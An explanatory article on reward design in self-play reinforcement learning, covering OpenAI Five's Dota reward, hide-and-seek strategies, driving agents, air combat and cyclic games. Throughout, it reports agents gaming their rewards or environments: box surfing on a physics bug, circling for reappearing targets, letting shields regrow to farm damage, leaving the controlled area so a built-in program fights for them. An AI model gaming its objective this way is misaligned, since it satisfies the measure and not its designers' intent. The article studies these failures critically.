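Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes. Each team tries to destroy a building called the ancient in the other's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, much of which comes from killing enemy heroes and the small computer-controlled soldiers known as creeps. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for the agent, and the win comes only at the end. OpenAI's staff therefore wrote down a list of events that players generally consider good or bad. They did this once,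 from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | the hero concerned |
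| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |
| Striking the blow that kills a creep (a "last hit") | −0.16 | the hero concerned |

**Penalties for good moves.** The last two entries, for killing enemies and creeps, are negative because the hero is already rewarded for the gold and experience that a kill brings. The deductions lower the total reward to a sensible level. A last hit earns about 0.4 in total after a deduction of 0.16, so the gold and experience alone must be worth about 0.56. Reading each entry separately would therefore give the wrong idea of what the agent is rewarded for.

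From each hero's reward, the program subtracts the average reward of the five enemies, which makes the game zero-sum. In the sumo calculation, subtracting the other wrestler's reward would cancel the two standing bonuses and the two penalties for a draw. Standing would then bring 0, a win at step 100 about 1,212 and a loss about −1,212. Fighting would have a higher expected reward than standing whenever the chance of winning was above one half, instead of 0.865. With the subtraction, the two sides can no longer both gain by avoiding a fight. An agent can still collect more bonuses than its opponent and lose, as in the territory game of the previous section.

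**Fading within each game.** Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so the late stages would produce most of the reward and training would neglect the opening. The program therefore multiplies every reward except the one for the result by

$$0.6^{\,T/10\ \text{min}}$$

where $T$ is the time since the game began. A barracks is nominally worth more than victory, but at minute 30 the factor is 0.216 and the barracks brings only 1.3 points, against an undiminished 5 for winning. Berner and colleagues introduced the factor to balance the stages of the game. It also makes the result weigh more towards the end, when the team can do most about it.

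**Team spirit.** The rewards in the table can mislead a hero that is paid for what a teammate did. They can also make heroes compete with their own side for gold. A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, regulates the sharing. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0$, the hero keeps the point. With $\tau = 0.5$, it gets 0.6 and the others get 0.1 each. With $\tau = 1$, all five get 0.2. OpenAI wanted full sharing in the end, because only the team's success counts. Less sharing worked better early on, because it was clearer which of a hero's own actions earned reward. In a test of early training, $\tau = 0$ worked best at the very start, and $\tau = 0.5$ worked best soon afterwards.

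Berner and colleagues say that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". The table supports this, because a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, so that reward is not the change in a potential. The reward for health comes closer because it depends on the change in health, but it decays over time, so a gain and a later loss of the same amount don't cancel. Gaining health at minute 10 adds nearly three times as much reward as losing the same amount at minute 30 subtracts.

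### How much did the dense reward help or hurt?

By this theory, OpenAI Five could therefore have learned something other than winning, and for most of a game its reward depended little on the result. In OpenAI's smaller comparison runs, the standard discount factor corresponded to a horizon of 180 seconds. At that horizon, a win ten minutes away adds only about 0.18 points to a hero's return, while destroying an outermost tower ten minutes into the game adds 1.35. An agent with such a short horizon depends on the bonuses to lead it towards a win. Here they mostly did, because destroying the enemy's towers and barracks almost always brings a team closer to the ancient behind them.

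The dense reward did lead the agents into one bad habit. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes, the paths between the bases, and fought whatever they met there. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. OpenAI then assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 points for each second spent in the wrong one. The lane assignments showed little benefit in a later test, so the agents might have abandoned the habit without them.

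OpenAI also tried training on the result alone, with the horizon extended to an hour. To the surprise of Berner and colleagues, the agent learned, reaching 155 on TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results. On that scale, a simple scripted program scores about 100 and the version that beat OG scores 254. The agent learned much more slowly than agents with the full reward and played the opening less well. Because the run was small, its lower rating does not show how strong an agent trained on the result alone could become. But the agent's progress suggests that the bonuses sped up learning more than they made it possible, even in a game of 20,000 decisions.

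The victory over OG is good evidence that an agent trained with a dense reward can still play excellently. Later that month, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although its human opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. These results do not establish that the bonuses did no harm. To test that, OpenAI would have needed a full-scale run in which the bonuses faded out, as in the run that revealed the wrestlers' habits.

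### Letting match results set the bonuses

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used a compromise between keeping the bonuses and removing them on a schedule. Their agents played two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. Besides rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding, each agent received a reward for moving towards the ball and another when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal.

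The first of these bonuses has the same flaw as the bicycle reward in the previous section, since there is no penalty for moving away. Liu and colleagues knew that their bonuses would produce bad behaviour if too large, but the right size was hard to find by hand.

A form of evolution set the reward weights. Thirty-two agents learned at the same time, each with its own weights. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could be replaced by a copy of the stronger agent, with small random changes to the weights. The bonuses guided learning from moment to moment, but only match results determined which weights survived. Some agents also had a separate discount factor for each reward, which evolved in the same way.

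The weight on moving towards the ball soon fell, and the agents, which had at first chased the ball in a crowd, spread out and began to pass. In one test, Liu and colleagues put two opponents in front of the player with the ball and a free teammate to its left. Over 100 trials, an agent from early in training made no successful passes, and a much later version made 76. With the teammate on the right, the number rose from 31 to 56. As their discount factors evolved, agents came to look further ahead for goals but quickly settled on short-term returns for the ball-chasing bonus.

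The bonuses clearly helped at the start, when agents that had them began beating a random player much sooner. It is harder to say how much the changing weights contributed later, because Liu and colleagues added the bonuses only to agents that were already evolving, and learning rates and other settings evolved along with the weights. A bad habit faded as its reward shrank, but the experiment doesn't establish that the shrinking reward was the cause.

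### When caution is rewarded twice

In sumo, the agents had a positive reason to avoid a fight. A reward that exaggerates the penalty for losing can also lead agents to avoid one. *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project by Wang and Soatto, tested this in a simplified wargame about defence planning. Two players with different roles allocate limited resources over 20 turns and choose their moves simultaneously. One set of agents learned from the game's own scoring rules. Others received an extra penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for taking action.

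Agents trained on the game's own rules improved steadily, and later versions beat earlier ones. When either extra term was added to the reward, agents tended to become passive and let games run out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to protect their score rather than compete. Wang and Soatto suggest that the original rules already reward caution, so the extra terms rewarded it twice.

For example, suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −2 and running out of time 0. A player should force a decision only if its chance of winning is above two thirds. At most one player can have a chance that high, and in an even game neither does, so both wait. Bansal and colleagues scored a draw as badly as a loss, which instead gives players a reason to force a decision.

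This small study supports only a modest conclusion. The agents with the added reward terms never reached the stable improvement that the project required before comparing styles of play, so Wang and Soatto could not compare cautious and ordinary agents that were both well trained. Training was also fragile for other reasons, and an earlier version of the method collapsed partway through, before they added a limit on how fast the policy could change. The passive play is consistent with the reward arithmetic, but unstable training may have caused some of it.

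### Driving, where there is nothing to win

Some self-play systems have no competition reward. Simulated cars that learn to drive among copies of themselves do not win or lose, so their designers have to build the whole objective from separate reward terms. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained such drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, following an earlier system called Gigaflow.

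A driver gets 0.25 points for reaching each waypoint on its route. It loses points for running a red light and for hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road, with larger losses for collisions at higher speed. Smaller terms cover harsh acceleration, position in the lane, alignment with the road and keeping moving. The program draws the weights of most terms at random for each driver and gives them to that driver's policy. The red-light penalty, for example, ranges from 0 to 1, so a driver with a penalty of 0.2 loses less by running a red light than it gains from one waypoint.

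The variation is deliberate, so that drivers have to cope with both careful and reckless others. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 did drive more recklessly. They make up a tenth of the population, so about 19% of pairs include at least one, but 49% of collisions involved one. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the penalties to their maximum.

The drivers still broke rules that the reward expressed badly or not at all. The line at a red light spans only the lane that enters the junction, and some drivers avoided the penalty for crossing it by going round it through the oncoming lane. The reward weights help explain why. If the alignment term refers to the lane the car is in, a driver loses at most about 0.25 points for each second on the wrong side, but 1 point for crossing the line. This manoeuvre accounted for an estimated 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team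 inspected. Most of the rest arose because the team's definition of a violation differed from that of CARLA, the simulator they used for testing.

The drivers' failure to follow the give-way rule was of a different kind, because no term rewarded giving way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the lines from the drivers changed the outcome of only one encounter. The drivers had learned to avoid each other, as the collision penalty required, but ignored the rule when settling who went first. A reward term for giving way would be the obvious remedy, but the team has not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way.

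The reward may not be the only cause. On one set of CARLA routes, Gigaflow had a driving score of 93, compared with about 30 for the Tartu drivers, and ran very few red lights. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, its treatment of traffic lights was very similar. But Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger, and it trained on CARLA's own maps. Whether agents find and keep using a gap in the reward can depend on the rest of the training.

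Another design makes it harder for agents to accept violations in exchange for progress. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is. It can then no longer reach its goal, whatever weight the violation has in its own reward, and it becomes an obstacle for the other cars.

### Which bonuses did harm?

Whether a bonus does harm depends mainly on whether an agent can keep collecting it without getting closer to a win, more than on its size. In sumo, each step upright earned only 0.5% of the reward for winning, but a wrestler could stand for the whole match, and the agents stopped wrestling. Destroying a barracks in Dota 2 nominally earned more than victory, yet the agents became champions, since a team can destroy each building only once. Gold is closer to the standing bonus because a hero can gather it for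 as long as the game lasts. However, the enemy's reward for gold is subtracted from the team's, so a team comes out ahead only if it gathers more than the enemy.

The same bonus can also be harmless in one setting and ruinous in another, as the drones' progress reward was, depending on whether the track had obstacles. Success on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a dense reward is safe on new ones. Fading the bonus out by the end of training avoids this problem if the agents can still unlearn what it taught them. This works only when the result of the game captures what the designers want. The Tartu drivers, for example, would have no reward left to learn from if every bonus faded to zero.

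## Can agents win in ways the designers never intended?

An agent can win in ways its designers did not intend, even after every bonus has been faded out and the only reward is the result of the game. This happens because the game's program may allow moves that nobody thought of. The best-known examples come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used the game to test whether competition would lead agents to use tools without any reward for doing so.

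### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite reward. Agents that stray too far outside an 18-metre square get −10.

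Without discounting, hiders earn 144 points if they stay out of sight for the whole game and lose 144 if they are always in view. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps, although the reward has no term for either.

| Strategy | Who learned it | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both teams | from the start |
| Building forts from locked boxes | hiders | about 25 million |
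| Climbing into forts with a ramp | seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | hiders | about 110 million |
| "Box surfing" | seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | about 458 million |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The other counts come from Baker and colleagues, who had expected locking the ramps to be the agents' final strategy.

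In box surfing, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort, where it jumps in. This works because the simulator's movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent isn't on the ground, and grabbing binds the agent to the object. A seeker that stands on a box and holds it can therefore push itself sideways and take the box along.

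A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because they would have to push against the crate to move, and that would push it backwards as hard as it pushed them forwards. In the simulator, the agent can move without pushing against anything, so no opposing force cancels the motion.

The hiders' counter-strategy only partly worked. Their reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

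Surfing appeared some 270 million games after the seekers had seemingly lost their last tool. Anyone who stopped training at that point would have seen no sign that the movement rule was faulty. Smaller runs might have revealed even less, because those with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the stage of locking the ramps. A short run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that a game has none.

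### More gaps in the same game

The agents found other errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, reports that early versions of the arena had no boundary, and that hiders picked up a wall as a shield and backed away from the seekers forever. It says they always won this way, but Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's own post says hiders ran off with a box only "in rare cases". Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. Seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

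One of the strangest strategies worked within the game's normal physics. In a variant of the game, the seekers earned 3 points for each food pellet they collected, and the hiders lost 3. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. The designers had frozen the seekers to give the hiders time to build, but had not prevented the hiders from moving them.

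### A wrong reward or a wrong game

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is wrong and cases where the game is wrong, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors examples. A game can be wrong because it has a bug or because it lacks a rule the designers assumed. Box surfing came from a wrong game, since the seekers did find the hiders, as the reward intended.

Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But boats also score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet averaged about 20% more points than human players. Although this was not self-play, it shows that the presence of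 rivals does not by itself prevent agents from exploiting a badly chosen reward. The agent was rewarded for points, so it had no incentive to win the race when hitting targets earned more.

In a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields, but some units' shields grow back, so the agents learned to let their enemies recover. For example, destroying an enemy with 40 points of health and 20 of shield without a pause earns 60 points for damage, but each time the agents let the shield grow back and strip it again, they earn another 20.

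In other runs the designers left out the shaping reward, and the agents learned to raise their scores by running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program, a competent player, then took over and fought the battle for them. The reward for winning was correct, and the fault was in the software around the game.

The line between the two faults is blurry, as Dharna and colleagues admit. The StarCraft designers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over. If they had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behaviour as a faulty reward. The lagoon is also a borderline case, because the same score might have been a reasonable reward if the targets had not reappeared. The division is still useful for deciding what to repair. The collection provides little evidence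 of how often such things happen, since its compilers chose the cases for being surprising.

### Simulated air combat

It is harder to say whether the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials exploited a fault at all. In this contest, which the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2020, programs fought one on one in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, credits Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate attacks from the front.

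The scoring made such attacks attractive. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it along with their own program, Lockheed Martin's runner-up. The simulator fires no actual shots. A plane takes damage whenever it is between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the opponent's nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second is

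$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

which is 1 at the shortest range and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. The environment's reward is the damage an agent has dealt. An agent wins if its opponent runs out of health or drops below 1,000 feet, and the fight is a draw after 300 seconds.

Pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent, where it cannot shoot back. Lockheed's program switched between three policies, one of which was rewarded for taking that position. The other two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent and hitting it, and penalised for being hit or flying too low, but their rewards had no term for the direction of approach. They learned to attack from every side, including head on.

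In a head-on attack both planes can do damage, so it favours whoever aims better. The programs had a large advantage because the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position and motion, without sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a co-host of the event, a former Air Force weapons-school student, called Heron's aim "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was very different from real F-16 combat training. Collisions may matter too. Pope and colleagues do not list them among the ways a fight can end, but they are a major concern for real pilots flying straight at each other.

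The tactic was therefore probably more useful in the simulator than it would be in real flight. Measuring the difference would require a rerun with noisy sensors and a realistic penalty for near misses. Heron's program broke none of the contest's rules, though, and those rules applied equally to its opponents.

A gap in the rules does no harm if using it is harder than playing as intended. For example, a plane that drops below 1,000 feet loses, so an agent could try to lure opponents towards the ground instead of shooting them. But in the tests Pope and colleagues used to choose their final program, only 8 of its 191 wins came from opponents dropping below the limit.

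### What an opponent adds

When an agent learns alone, a loophole stays open until a designer notices it. In self-play, the loophole hurts an opponent, and training pushes that opponent to counter it. The hiders learned to lock the boxes because they lost points when seekers surfed on them, even though nobody had told the hiders that surfing was a bug.

The same pressure also makes agents more likely to find loopholes. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, the seekers could no longer get into the forts by ordinary play, so any odd move that got them in was valuable. A lone agent rewarded for finding objects in a fixed maze would have no such reason to keep looking after it had learned a good route.

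However, the opponent can only respond with moves that the game allows. Seekers can't stop a hider that starts running 96 steps before they can move, and they can't retrieve a ramp that has left the arena. In the food game, the seekers could do nothing while the hiders walled them in. In such cases, more training refines the exploit, and a designer has to step in. Self-play can also miss loopholes that an outside opponent could use. A strong Go program, for example, lost to an opponent that exploited its scoring rules.

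When a loophole benefits both sides, neither has a reason to counter it. Such loopholes can't exist in a strictly zero-sum game, but many training rewards are not zero-sum. In sumo, for example, the bonus for standing gave both wrestlers a reason to leave each other alone.

Dharna and colleagues describe a related case in PAIRED, a method with three learners. One designs tasks, and the other two, the antagonist and the protagonist, attempt them. The designer and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which should produce tasks that are difficult but possible. When Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with the designer changing the resistance of the robot's joints during an attempt, the designer apparently learned to tell the antagonist from the protagonist. It made the task easy for the antagonist and hard for the protagonist, which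 widened the gap in scores without teaching the protagonist anything. Only the protagonist was disadvantaged, and it had no way to prevent this. Dennis and colleagues never fully established how the designer told the two apart.

### Was box surfing a failure?

Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of six strategies that serve as evidence that competition produces growing complexity. In the same paper's closing discussion, they also cite it as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment, and they call for ways to build environments "without these unwanted behaviors". Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did".

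The seekers' strategy can fairly be called inventive. They combined a box, a locked ramp and an odd property of movement into a plan the designers had not foreseen, and used it to achieve what the reward described. Dharna and colleagues note that the same kind of learning produced AlphaGo's celebrated Move 37, which broke with centuries of Go convention and helped win the game. An agent cannot distinguish a brilliant move from one that exploits a bug if the program allows both.

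Dharna and colleagues, however, say that the designers wanted strategies like those a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics. Surfing also affected the hiders, who weren't exploiting the bug themselves but learned to spend scarce preparation time locking boxes against a physically impossible attack.

The disagreement mostly disappears once the purpose of the training is clear. If the aim is to test whether competition keeps producing new strategies, surfing is as good an example as climbing a ramp. If the aim is to teach skills for a real robot, climbing a ramp might carry over, but surfing can't. Baker and colleagues had both aims to some extent, as they hoped for "human-relevant skills" in a physically realistic world.

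Some agents train in an imitation of a game and can then be tested in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent discovered ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from shooting, and it could even make a fireball vanish as it formed. These tricks don't work in the real game, so a policy that relies on them scores well in training by exploiting the imitation's errors and then fails in Doom.

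Baker and colleagues tested whether skills learned in hide-and-seek transferred to five new tasks in the same simulator. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did better on three of them than agents trained from scratch or agents trained first to explore. When the task was to build a shelter around an object, which is close to what hiders do in every game, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. Since fort building transferred so poorly within one simulator, physical plausibility alone is not much reason to expect a skill to work outside it.

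Even a change of computer can alter the result. Pope and colleagues found that their program's outputs differed by about one part in a million on another type of graphics processor. With 50 decisions per simulated second, these differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The researchers rounded the program's inputs and actions to make its behaviour consistent.

### Repairs and what they lead to

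Penalties are the quickest fix, but their size and timing matter. A single 10-point penalty would not have deterred hiders from running away, because staying hidden instead of being seen is worth up to 288 points over a game. If the penalty applies at every step they spend outside the play area, hiders get −9 per step even when nobody sees them, which is worse than the −1 for being caught.

In the food game, Baker and colleagues subtracted a point from hiders that came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. They wanted to keep the hiders near the food, but the penalty did not apply while the hiders were trapping the seekers. When the researchers extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, this time by staying in the middle and using a long box to push them into the corner. This took about twice as much training, 140 billion samples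 instead of 70 billion.

**Changing the game** deals with the fault more directly, but can create new ones. Walls stopped the endless running, but also gave the hiders corners through which to push the ramps. Letting agents move only while they touch the ground would stop surfing, but it would also stop seekers from walking up ramps, a behavior the designers welcomed. A better patch would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on, as happens in reality, though every such correction makes the simulator more complicated and may contain its own errors.

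Randomising the world keeps an agent from relying on the peculiarities of one arena, but it did not prevent surfing, which appeared only when the worlds were varied enough. With random walls, object positions and numbers of players, agents developed all six strategies. Without walls but with everything else random, they developed four. With one player per team and a fixed layout, they developed only two. Baker and colleagues think that variety helps agents discover how to use tools, and surfing depends on the same discoveries. All the random worlds also shared the faulty movement rule, so a seeker that learned to surf in one could surf in the others.

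Randomisation works against an exploit only if it varies what the exploit depends on. For surfing, this would mean varying how forces act on agents from game to game, so that a seeker could not rely on the box moving. Pope and colleagues plan to do something similar for air combat, using randomised simulations and incomplete information about the opponent before their program flies a real aircraft.

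## Why can an agent that holds its own against itself lose to strangers?

An agent trained by self-play can lose to an unfamiliar opponent even with the right reward and a perfect simulator, because its own copies may never test its weaknesses.

A rock-paper-scissors player that throws rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each averages 0 against a copy of itself, because it wins as often as it loses. Against an opponent who always throws paper, it loses 60% of games, wins 20% and draws the rest, for an average loss of 0.4 points per game. The copy doesn't exploit this weakness as fully because it throws paper only 20% of the time.

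Training does respond to the weakness. Against the 60-20-20 mix, paper earns 0.4 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.4, so a learner starts to throw more paper. But that only starts the familiar cycle from paper to scissors and back to rock.

In larger games, an agent can also lose skills it doesn't practice. If its opponents never attack from the left, it gets no practice at defending there. Changes to its neural network that improve the rest of its play can then erase what it had learned about defending that side.

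### Why the learner goes round in circles

Suppose the learner changes the probability of each move in proportion to how well the move does against its current copy. If $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, this rule, known as the replicator dynamics, gives

$$\frac{d \ln p_R}{dt} = p_S - p_P, \qquad \frac{d \ln p_P}{dt} = p_R - p_S, \qquad \frac{d \ln p_S}{dt} = p_P - p_R$$

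The three right-hand sides add up to zero, so the product $p_R\,p_P\,p_S$ never changes. It starts at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The even mixture, which no opponent can exploit, has a product of 1/27, or about 0.037, so the learner never reaches it. The learner instead cycles from 60% rock to 60% paper to 60% scissors and back, averaging exactly 0 against its copy throughout.

The same equations show why old copies are useful. Every probability returns to its starting value after a full lap, so the right-hand sides average zero over the lap, which means each move's probability averages 1/3. An opponent drawn at random from all the copies saved during the lap therefore plays each move equally often, even though no single copy does. Against such opponents, the agent no longer gains by chasing the latest copy's bias.

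### Games with and without a best player

Not every game leads learners in circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result of $v$ against $w$ is the difference

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats every opponent the predecessor could beat, so self-play steadily produces stronger agents. In a cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all possible opponents, and any gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides is the sum of a transitive part, which self-play relies on to make progress, and a cyclic part.

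One test of this used Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each spread 10 coins over three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The split (6, 0, 4) beats (5, 5, 0), (0, 4, 6) beats (6, 0, 4), and (5, 5, 0) beats (0, 4, 6). Given the same amount of training, the final agent from self-play did worse than the output of three methods that keep a population of agents.

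Part of that gap came from comparing one agent with many. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed two of the three other methods in Blotto, though it was still the worst in a related game. Self-play had therefore found useful strategies in Blotto, but its last agent didn't combine them.

### Do cycles fade as players improve?

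Theorists study Blotto because it is so cyclic, but games that people play for fun may be different. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such games have many cycles among mediocre players and few among the best. Drawn with skill as height and the number of strategies that beat one another in circles as width, such a game looks like a spinning top.

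The middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player uses its early stones to signal an identity number. Both players then check a fixed table to see which number should win, and play to produce that result. The table can be filled in any way, so it can make each number beat the next and the last beat the first. Nobody would play Go like this, but Czarnecki and colleagues argue that learning programs may suffer more from such cycles than people do.

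"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" examined nine games for evidence about ordinary play. For most of them, the study created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random choices of standard search programs, then worked out the result of every pairing. Groups of strategies that counter one another were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, except in Blotto, where they kept growing with skill.

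Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with pools of different sizes. Each pool started with the weakest players, and they repeatedly replaced its oldest player with the weakest available player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled through strategies, while pools above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. Finding the critical size for a real game would require searching the entire game, which would be enough to solve it.

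This is a good reason to expect self-play to need less variety as agents improve, but it does not show that strong agents are hard to exploit. The sampled players were skilled mostly because they looked ahead, whereas a neural network can play well in familiar positions and badly in others. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, and other researchers have since beaten very strong Go programs with strategies that would fail against a competent amateur.

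### The collapse in Territory Paint Wars

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, recorded a collapse in a game simple enough for agents to train on a personal computer. As in the earlier territory example, two agents, here called Pink and Green, compete to hold more of a board's 100 tiles at the end. Each agent paints the tiles it stands on. At each of 250 steps, it either moves or locks its current tile, which its opponent can then never repaint. The agents have separate networks and learn at the same time.

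After 84,000 training games, the first version won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that acted at random. Two random players would each win half, so training had made the agent worse than no training.

Singh traced this to five faults. The most dramatic was that the program gave an agent 0.05 points at every step for each lock it had placed so far, instead of rewarding each lock once. Five locks placed at step 50 brought 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50 extra points over the remaining 200 steps, while gaining a tile brought 0.1. Returns ranged from −10,000 to +10,000. The lock bonus alone can't explain those extremes, since even an agent with all 100 tiles locked for the whole game would collect only 1,250 points.

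The other four faults were:

- The agents received no reward for winning.
- The program decided who had won by comparing total rewards, which the lock bonus had distorted, instead of counting tiles.
- The network received inputs on very different scales, such as positions from 0 to 9 and a step counter from 0 to 250.
- The learning algorithm judged each move by all the discounted rewards up to the end of the game. With a discount factor of 0.99, only about 8% of a reward at the last step reaches the first move.

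For the last of these, Singh switched to generalized advantage estimation, which scores a move mostly by the rewards and predicted prospects of the next 20 steps or so. The repaired reward gave the same amounts as the territory example for tiles, new locks and the result.

After these repairs, the agent won 73.5% of its games against the random player at game 8,000, but only 21.6% by game 12,000. Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50% throughout, so anyone who watched only that figure would have missed the collapse. Singh calls this competitive overfitting and attributes it to co-adaptation, in which each agent specialised in countering the other and lost the ability to play well against anyone else.

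A trained agent could, for example, lose to random moves if both agents in self-play come to spend most of their time on a few tiles near their starting points. They would split their games evenly with each other, but a random player, which moves on four steps out of five, would wander further and paint more.

### How much did random opponents help?

To address this, Singh had Green act at random in 20% of training games. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Pink won an average of 77.1% of games against the random player at game 12,000, with results ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

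The agents that recovered had trained regularly against the random player, whereas those that collapsed had not trained against it at all. The 77.1% therefore shows that an agent can learn to beat an opponent it practises against, but not how it would do against a third player. A random player is also a very weak standard.

Singh also removed the repairs one at a time:

| Version | Wins against the random player |
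|---|---|
| All repairs, average of 10 runs | 77.1% |
| All repairs, seed 42 | 93.9% |
| No reward for winning or losing | 87.1% |
| No random opponents in training | 21.6% |
| No rescaling of inputs | 12.6% |
| No generalized advantage estimation | 9.6% |

Each of the last four rows comes from a single run. The ten complete runs differ from one another by up to 38 percentage points, so we can't tell from the 87.1% whether the reward for winning helped or hurt. The result is still evidence that an agent can learn to beat a random player from the tile and lock rewards alone, which is plausible because winning this game mostly requires gaining tiles.

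Co-adaptation does not easily explain the last two rows. Those agents met the random player in a fifth of their training games and still lost to it almost nine times out of ten. So an agent can do worse than random for reasons other than unfamiliar opponents, such as a learning algorithm that fails to assign credit. There was only one run of the version that collapsed, so we cannot tell how much of the fall came from overfitting to Green and how much from unstable learning.

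A high self-play win rate can mislead, just as an even one can. In the run without rescaled inputs, Pink was winning 97–100% of its recent training games by game 8,400, yet it finished with 12.6% against the random player.

This is one author's study of one game and one learning algorithm. Its practical advice, to test regularly against a fixed outside player, takes little effort to follow and would still apply if the explanation were wrong.

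### Had the pair reached a Nash equilibrium?

Singh describes the result of the collapse as "a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly-specialised policies". That cannot be right if the game is about winning. The rules treat both sides alike, and each side won half of 1,000 games between random players. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game beats or ties every other policy on average, so a policy that loses to strangers on average cannot be an equilibrium policy.

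If some policy can beat Pink on average, Green could do better than break even by adopting it, so the pair is not in equilibrium. The random player is such a policy. Fewer than 2% of games end in a tie, so Pink lost at least 76% of its games against the random player. Green could therefore have raised its own win rate from about 50% to at least 76% by acting at random.

The pair might still have been in equilibrium in a different game, the one the reward defines. Both agents earn 0.5 for every lock, so their interests are not strictly opposed, and an equilibrium policy in such a game isn't guaranteed to do well against strangers. Green might have won more often by acting at random but collected fewer points for tiles and locks. But the same reward led to good results against the random player in other runs, so the reward can't be the whole cause of the collapse.

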